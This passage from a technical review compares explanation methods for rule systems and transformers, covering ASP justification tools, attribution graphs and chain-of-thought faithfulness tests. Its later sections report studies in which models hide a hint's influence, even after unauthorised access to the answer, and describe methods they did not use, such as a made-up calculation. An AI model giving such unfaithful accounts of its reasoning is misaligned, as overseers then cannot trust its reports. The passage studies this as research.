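The tools differ most in how they treat absent facts. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents xclingo, which lets a programmer attach English labels to rules and then builds trees from the rules that fired. These trees never include negative conditions, so in the bank example the tree would show only that there was an application, and the applicant would not learn that the program had checked for flags.

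In the main example that Cabalar and colleagues use, a lamp stays off from one moment to the next. Twenty steps later, a full justification would have to list all the combinations of actions that could have turned it on but did not happen. To avoid such lists, they accept that xclingo cannot answer why the lamp was not turned on. This limit matters when a loan is refused. If refusal is only the absence of approval, xclingo cannot explain it unless the programmer writes a separate rule that derives `refused`.

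Another tool, xASP2, explains why facts are true or false. According to *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023), it derives each explanation from a set of facts assumed to be false, which it tries to keep small, and draws the result as a graph. This took a few seconds in the test cases. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) adds that xASP2 first works out, without guessing, which facts must be false, and then makes as few further assumptions as possible. The 2023 paper compares twelve approaches, eight of which can explain why a fact is false.

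The justifications can still be long, and a single absence can have very many of them. If eight rules could have flagged an application and each fails on three separate conditions, there are 3^8 = 6,561 ways to justify that no rule flagged it. Arias and colleagues note that justifying facts irrelevant to the question can make the number of justifications grow exponentially with the size of the program.

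Their system, s(CASP), avoids much of this growth by starting from a question and ignoring anything irrelevant to it. They tested it on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes about 80 pages of rules. Its explanation for choosing ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug, listed the stage of the disease, a measurement of heart function, and the absence of any evidence of pregnancy, which a doctor may want to double-check. The program had 1,024 answer sets because unrelated treatments could be included or left out. To justify the selected and discarded treatments, xclingo needed 1 minute 53 seconds, while s(CASP) needed 0.35 seconds because it built only the relevant part of one answer set.

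s(CASP) normally prints only one sufficient reason for a conclusion. In one example, an eye-treatment program does not recommend laser surgery for a patient named Peter. Two conditions rule it out: Peter's lack of money and the choice of corrective lenses. The printed explanation includes only the lack of money. A bank customer with two grounds for refusal could be told about only one, fix it and be refused again.

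Programmers can also shorten a tree by hiding steps. Cabalar and colleagues warn that readability falls as a rule system grows, and describe choosing the right amount of information as a design task in itself. The steps left in the tree are accurate, but the reader has to trust the programmer's judgement about which steps were relevant.

Data2Concept's ASP programs choose the descriptions with the lowest total error, so the full reason for a choice is that every alternative was worse. A tree of supporting rules does not show that comparison. In 2020, xclingo could not yet properly handle programs that minimise a quantity.

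Even a complete tree can record bad reasoning. Gemou and Lamprou (2025), in *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, used a language model to turn medical texts into ASP rules and xclingo to display the diagnoses. In their tree for a patient with chickenpox, the program infers a high fever from a mild fever, and the mild fever from a loss of appetite. The solver applied the rules correctly, but few doctors would accept that a patient has a high fever because they are not eating. Readers who know some medicine can see this flaw in the tree, but the tree may reassure those who don't.

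### Can people use the rules they read?

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for programs that learn from data. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more examples. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the examples alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that this makes explanation an empirical question, which researchers should settle by testing whether people can use what they were told.

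Muggleton and colleagues ran the first such tests on logic programs. They defined the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course read four small programs about family relations and answered seven questions on each. Some saw familiar names such as `father`, and others saw meaningless ones such as `q1`. Familiar names made the programs easier to understand. The students also had to say what each program defined. For "grandparent", the 50 who were right averaged 6.56 correct answers, against 5.04 for those who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor", which is defined in terms of itself, 32 were right, and they averaged 5.75 against 3.08. Recognizing the relation may have helped students answer, or students who are better at answering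 may also be better at naming. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people will understand rule traces that consist of identifiers such as `measure_range`.

The second experiment used an invented field of chemistry with the same hidden structure as "grandparent". Twenty-two students tried to work out the rule from examples, and one succeeded. The others averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After reading four rules that a learning program had derived from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. Another 21 students who saw the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. People can therefore apply rules they failed to discover. But these readers had training in Prolog and only four short rules to read, and on average they still got at least a quarter of the questions wrong.

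Longer rules can harm a person's understanding. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. A program had learned a winning strategy as logical rules, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. They analysed results from 58 online participants with middling initial scores. Half received the explanations, and the other half practised without them.

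- For positions that a player could win in one move, the explanations made no difference.
- For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028).
- For wins in three moves, it did worse (p = 0.005).

The rule for a three-move win has seven clauses written out in full. The researchers estimated from the players' descriptions of their strategies that the online participants could handle about two clauses and a group of students about four. They concluded that an explanation helps only if it is short and applying it is easier than working out the answer unaided. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates these limits as conjectures about working memory. The evidence for harm comes from one small sample and one game, and the players had to remember the strategy during the test. Someone who checks a sentence against its rule trace can keep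 the trace on the screen, so the limit may be less strict. But a trace from Concept2Text covers six stages of rewriting and is far longer than seven clauses.

Converting rules into fluent prose does not remove the difficulty. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), a program learned rules for finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Language models then turned the rules into explanations, which other language models scored higher than the handwritten templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 learned from practice with feedback, 62 also received the generated explanations and 42 received short explanations by experts. They all then chose tests for circuits and for two related problems, finding a clog in a network of pipes and finding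 a number in an ordered list.

The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the problems (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). In a later, exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations helped on circuits but the generated ones did not, even though the language models had rated the generated ones highly. Ai and colleagues attribute this to length. The experts stated the central rule briefly, while the generated explanations were well structured but wordy, and the language models had not marked them down for wordiness.

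## What can be seen inside a transformer while it writes?

A language model leaves no record of rules applied, so researchers have to infer from its internal numbers how it produced a word. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for explaining these models into local explainability, which accounts for single predictions, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the network's inner workings.

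### Scoring the input

The simplest methods give each input token a score for its influence on the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes several kinds. Perturbation methods delete or replace a token and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if the numbers representing the token changed slightly. Surrogate methods use a much simpler model to imitate the network's behaviour around one input. Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens.

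Suppose a model writing a hospital report is given the reading "60 bpm" and the word "bradycardia" (an abnormally slow heartbeat), and either is enough to make it write that the heart rate dropped. Deleting only one of them changes nothing, so a perturbation method that deletes one at a time gives both a score of zero. A Shapley method adds them one after the other, in both orders, and credits each with the change it causes. The first one added gets all the credit, so each scores 0.5 on average. If the model needed both before it wrote "dropped", the second would get all the credit, and each would again score 0.5. The Shapley scores are the same whether the model needs either input or both, whereas a symbolic rule specifies its conditions. Some methods score pairs or groups of tokens to address this, but these scores still do not show what happens between input and output.

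### Finding features

Each layer of a transformer applies attention and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP consists of neurons, units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a number. Most neurons react to several unrelated things. One proposed reason, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

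Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to undo this. It rewrites a token's numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original numbers from that list. The entries are called features. Because few are active at once, a feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

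Sparse autoencoders describe the network's state at one point, but not how one state leads to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each feature typically combines very many neurons, which makes it hard to trace a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In 2024 they explored transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input and can therefore replace it.

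Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at the AI company Anthropic in which a feature can contribute to its own layer and to all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the list of numbers that represents a token in layer $\ell$. The matrix $W_{enc}$ converts it into feature activations $a^{\ell}$, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. The matrices $W_{dec}$ combine the active features of this layer and all earlier ones into $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, an estimate of the MLP's output. Training minimizes the sum of the estimate's squared error and a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million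 features. On average 235 are active per token, and the reconstruction error is about 22 per cent.

### Linking features into a graph

With a trained transcoder, researchers can draw an attribution graph for one prompt.

1. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add an error term wherever its estimate is off. The result produces exactly the original output, but only for this prompt.
2. They fix the attention proportions at the values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
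3. They calculate these contributions. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, the activation of *s* times the weight of the connection.
4. They remove the parts that contribute least to the output.
5. They name the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. They suppress or replace groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

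Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

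### How a model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. One path in its graph deals with the approximate size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for adding two such numbers, and then to one for sums near 92. Another path deals with the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for adding such a pair, and then to one for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also identify a path of intermediate precision.)

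The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs such an intermediate step because a feature only adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. A single feature could not, for example, directly recognise only the pairs of digits that sum to 5. The contributions of 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined total as those of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if both correct pairs exceed the threshold, at least one of the wrong pairs must too.

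Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing some of the model's features. Without the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The path for the approximate size still worked, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such figures. The tests confirm that there are two separate paths, but the graph does not predict every answer.

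The addition feature is also active in texts without a plus sign. It helped the model predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A model describing a table could likewise calculate a figure without showing the calculation in its text.

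Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had found 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph had the same addition features as before, and the published paths include no carrying step. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and to calculate them through a separate process. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, classify the answer as incomplete rather than false. That seems lenient, since the model described a step that the researchers did not find. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the same kind of graph to a model's written reasoning.

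### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well transcoders could replace parts of an 18-layer research model. Without the error terms, their best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half the test cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

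With the error terms included, the output always matches, but nobody can interpret those terms. In one representative graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, and the other 39 per cent started in error terms. Pruning a graph further reduces how much it explains. For a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score, which gives partial credit for partly explained steps, was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55 and 0.58 with 27.

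The graphs also do not explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active just after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. This limitation is serious for data-to-text generation, where the program must choose which figures to mention. A graph might show which cell of a table a number came from without showing why the network selected that cell.

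By default, the graphs contain only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer, it may be because the first group was inactive, and the graph would not include those features. The ASP tool xclingo has a similar gap, since its trees leave out negative conditions.

Even a clear graph can misrepresent the steps, because the transcoder is trained to match the MLPs' outputs, not to compute them in the same way. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides any of those steps the network really takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*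 reports the same problem in a toy network whose logic the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced multi-step circuits with sums of single steps that behaved identically, and the penalty for active features encouraged this.

### Cost and access in late 2026

Training the transcoder is the most demanding step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a model with two billion weights and about 3,844 hours for one with nine billion. Once it is trained, an experienced researcher can usually understand a graph within one to two hours when the method works, though checking it takes longer.

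Other groups can now do this on small models with published weights. The free tool *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, calculates graphs and runs interventions for any model that already has transcoders. According to SourcePulse's summary, it needs about 15 GB of graphics memory for the two-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library developed with public funding from Germany and Canada, trains cross-layer transcoders. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Memory is still a constraint, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its calculations to the 7,500 most influential features of each graph.

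*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and naming that Ameisen and colleagues did by hand, and it works directly with neurons, without training a transcoder. But every version of the method has to read the network's internal values, so a customer who only sends prompts to a company's model cannot use it. Anthropic's researchers could examine Claude 3.5 Haiku because they had its weights. In their plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, they acknowledge that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

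### Networks built to be read

Other researchers change the network so that it works more like a set of rules. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer during training so that they could convert it into a Python program. The numbers representing each token encode a fixed set of separate variables, and each attention head (one of several attention operations in a layer) compares two of these variables and selects a single token. One model learned, when given a letter, to repeat the number that followed it earlier in the text. Its first head copies the preceding token, and its second finds a number that came after the same letter.

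The Python program computes exactly what the transformer does, so a programmer can pause it at any line. Friedman and colleagues report that these transformers performed about as well as ordinary ones of comparable size on small tasks such as sorting, recognising names and classifying texts. The tasks did not include writing reports.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a less restrictive approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

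The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to determine which closing mark the model writes. Another circuit detects nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close nested lists incorrectly. The model did make this previously unknown error, which is strong evidence for their explanation. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

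Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than equally capable dense ones, so they consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a rule for each remaining weight. They set a weight to zero and find the places in a text where the predictions change most. A language model then writes Python functions to describe these places, such as "the current token is 200, 201 or 202". They test each function *f* by restoring the weight only where *f* is true, and then only where it is false:

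$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{\Delta CE}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\neg f} - CE_0}{\Delta CE}$$

$CE_0$ is the intact model's prediction error, and $\Delta CE$ is the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. $CE_f$ and $CE_{\neg f}$ are the errors in the two tests. Suppose removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where *f* is true lowers the error to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. To pass, a function needs a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and it must be true in no more than half of all positions. This function meets the first two requirements.

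On new text, 15 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably, compared with 9.6 per cent in another sparse model and 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate ordinary trained transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They prove that an exact translation exists if a linear formula can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales a token's numbers. But the translated program grows exponentially with the size of the network, so they remove parts and substitute standard operations. They accept the result if it gives the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of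 inputs.

This often produced short programs for small models that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on, such as a program that finds the most frequent symbol by counting. It failed for models that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suspect that these models use more tangled mechanisms.

### Compared with a rule trace

| Method | Complete? | Exact? | Who labels the parts? |
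|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace in Concept2Text | For the rules, but not for random choices between wordings | Yes | The developer, when writing the rules |
| Scores for input tokens | No, input only | Depends on the method | Nobody, since the parts are words |
| Attribution graph | No, leaves out attention and inactive features | Exact output for one prompt, approximate steps | A person or another program, afterwards |
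| Transformer converted to Python | Yes | Yes | A person has to work out what the variables mean |
| Sparse circuit | For one narrow task | Approximate | A person, in about a day |
| Rules for single weights | 15 per cent of nonzero weights at best | Approximate | A language model |
| Transformer translated into RASP | For some small models | Exact before simplification, at least 90 per cent agreement after it | Standard operations where they fit, otherwise a person |

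Feature labels are a separate source of error. A feature's label is a guess based on examples, whereas a reader can always look up what a rule does, even if its name is unhelpful. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from ordinary text, they thought one feature recognised sums ending in 5, but it recognised a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They found the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and checking exactly when the feature was active. No such complete check exists for a feature labelled "cautious tone" or "important change in the data".

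## Do a language model's own explanations describe how it reached its answer?

People who want to know why a language model gave an answer usually read its chain of thought or ask the model. Both take much less work than building an attribution graph and need no access to the weights. But the model produces the explanation by the same token-by-token prediction as the answer, and nothing ensures that it correctly describes that process. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it described a carrying step that researchers did not find in its attribution graph. To find out how common such mismatches are, researchers often add something to the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it.

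### The hint test

In a hint test, a model answers the same multiple-choice question twice, and the second prompt includes a suggested answer. Suppose the model first answers B, and the researchers then add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model still answers B, they set the case aside. If it switches to D, they take the hint to be the cause and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The score is the share of switched cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, pick the suggestion at random from the options the model did not choose. They also make the model always write its highest-scoring token, so that random sampling cannot cause the switch.

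Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

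In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Anthropic's summary, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. For more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. The chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than the others, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

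### Results from 2026

Figures from 2026 range from about 20 to almost 90 per cent, partly because researchers count different things. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models with published weights and searches their texts for keywords such as "professor". On average, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced:

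| Hint mentioned in | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who saw only the final answer would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases. Keyword matching is a generous measure because it also counts chains of thought that name the professor only to disagree. Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought and argues that faithfulness is not an objective property that one number per model can express.

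*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports a much lower rate. Models mentioned the hint unprompted in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials, although they confirmed having seen it in 99.4 per cent of cases when asked afterwards. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. But a model can see a hint without using it. The 1,908 trials seem to include some in which the hint changed nothing, and an explanation of those answers would not need to mention it.

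Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, replaced the suggested answer with a clue about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a model writes about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt reveals the user's politics. The clue is either a short profile or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model has to infer the preference. It arrives either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. The researchers looked for an explicit decision to adapt the answer, which is stricter than a mention. If $F$ is the share of answers that match the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share that match it without a record is

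$$U = F\,(1 - V)$$

With $F$ = 0.5 and $V$ = 0.6, for example, this is 0.2, or one answer in five.

The 15 models tested had between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, and several were released in 2026. Every model recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when it had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This gap matters for data-to-text generation because programs often fetch their data through tools.

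But some of the unrecorded cases may be coincidences. Each preference had only two sides, so a model that ignored the clue and picked a side anyway would match the user's side about half the time. The answers matched it between 43 and 58 per cent of the time in every condition. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the clue, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

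### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought cannot count as an explanation without further checks. They set four conditions and illustrate them with a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The third side is 13 centimetres, so the correct perimeter is 30 centimetres.

- Causal relevance: every step must matter to the answer. If a researcher can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
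- Causal dependence: the answer must result from the reasoning. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model answers 32 without mentioning that line, the written steps were not the real reason.
- Completeness: the text must include all the critical causes, though not every internal calculation.
- Soundness: the steps must follow the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

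Barez and colleagues call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, but also say soundness is not strictly required because a model can reason badly. An accurate report of bad reasoning is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

Chains of thought can fail these conditions even without a planted hint. For example, a model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16, then add 13 and get the right total, so it must have corrected the mistake outside the text. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, the value that led to 4. An attribution graph by Lindsey and colleagues indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint.

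Barez and colleagues attribute the mismatch between a model's explanations and its computation to the structure of transformers. A transformer processes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single line of argument. A transformer can also reach the same result in several ways. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12.

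Researchers collected the 1,000 most recent papers on chains of thought up to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify them. In 217 papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought being an accurate account of the model's computation. Of those papers, 186 used it as part of their method, for instance to diagnose errors, and 31 used it to argue that a system was safe. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), and it did not fall over time. The total of 217 is an estimate, because GPT-4o saw only excerpts.

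### Leaving out a cause or misdescribing it

Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the hint test rated at least 80 per cent of the explanations unfaithful for every type of hint. They dispute what this means. Any short account of a parallel process has to leave things out, so an explanation can describe part of the computation correctly and still omit the hint. The test would rate that explanation unfaithful, though it may only be incomplete. An explanation could also pass the test by mentioning a hint that had little influence.

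They therefore applied two other tests to the explanations that had failed. The first replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it and the explanation passes. In many settings more than 20 per cent of the explanations passed. The figure reached 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B when black squares marked the suggested option, and 72 per cent with two larger models. The second test retrains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether the answer it gives without a chain of thought changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations that they could test contained a step that passed. The results of the two tests also differed from each other, with Gemma-3-4B doing better on the first and worse on the second.

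Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer 128 times. If $n$ of these answers switch to the hinted option and $c$ of the $n$ explanations mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen explanations mentions it is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at $k$ = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When black squares or a line of metadata gave away the answer, more attempts barely raised the score of any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the models often leave out the professor's hint because they lack room, and that they treat the other hints differently.

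The rise alone is weak evidence, because the formula increases with $k$ whenever $c$ is above zero. If 10 of 100 explanations mention the hint, the result is 0.10 for one attempt and 0.84 for sixteen. A user normally reads one explanation, so 0.10 is the relevant figure. The contrast between the hints is more informative, because it suggests that these models can describe a person's advice as a reason but almost never do so for a visual mark.

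Their best evidence comes from swapping chains of thought between prompts. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with the hint. Let $c$ be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over all questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

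The indirect effect measures how the reasoning affects the answer when the hint is no longer in the prompt. For the professor's hint, it was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence and was not merely a justification added afterwards. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* takes a similar view. It suggests that models don't mention the hint because statements in a chain of thought mostly serve to reach the answer, and mentioning the hint may not help with that.

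This is good evidence against the claim that chains of thought have no effect on the answer, but it does not help a reader who wants to know the reason for a decision. For example, a loan file might contain the note "refuse this one", and a model might discuss the applicant's low income at length and then refuse the loan. The discussion of income would affect the decision, but the applicant would still not learn about the note. In the trigonometry example, the model's explanation was false as well as incomplete, because it presented a made-up calculation as its method.

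Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the explanations it marked as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and it found only 31 per cent of the explanations that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on explanations that contained no words from the hint, and their findings did not change.

### Finding the steps that mattered

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step in a chain of thought. They cut the chain off after a step, had the model complete it 50 times, and measured the share of completions that reached the original final answer. They defined a step's importance as the difference between this share with and without the step. In one solution to a geometry problem, two sentences that look almost equally important on the page had different effects. When the model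 wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, the share did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the share rose from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. When Qwen3-1.7B solved mathematics problems in its ordinary mode, only about 1.8 per cent of its steps were consequential. They then asked larger language models to find these steps by reading the text, and also trained some models for this task. Random guessing scores about 0.02 on their measure, and repeated measurements of the same steps put the best possible score at roughly 0.6.

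The best untrained judge scored about one-ninth of that limit. Trained judges reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with a wrong final answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. Mistakes may be easier to spot than insights. The consequential step in a wrong solution was also often the one that stated the answer, which is an easy pattern to learn. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, and most of the chains came from one small model. Their measure can give a necessary step a score of zero if the model would have worked out the same thing anyway on nearly every attempt.

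Another experiment added a hint to 100 moral questions about everyday conflicts. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's chains of thought with at least one consequential step fell from 58 per cent without the hint to 15 per cent with it. The hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a step that mentioned it would have made no difference to the answer.

Measurements of a model's internal features give similar grounds for caution. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a chain of thought. The two sets overlapped considerably. But when the overlap was above average, the chance that removing the shared features would have an above-average effect on the answer rose only from 50 to 54 per cent. Some features that affected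 the answer never appeared as words in the text.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a model's internal states. Its accuracy averaged about 0.75 on five collections of chains of thought from a Qwen3 model, where guessing would give 0.5. A language model that read only the text scored between 0.44 and 0.67. The detector was more accurate, but it needs access to the model's internal states.

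### Easy questions and hard ones

A chain of thought may affect a model's answer more when the model needs it to solve the problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions, inserted a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted how often the final answer was wrong.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after the inserted mistake |
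|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school mathematics, the model mostly continued as if the mistake were not there. The three rows are not directly comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted false statements in the others, so they also tested the missing combinations. False statements misled the model in only 6.5 per cent of the mathematics cases, while changed numbers misled it in 64.5 per cent of harder arithmetic problems. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the type of mistake. The experiment shows whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it matches the model's actual reasons.

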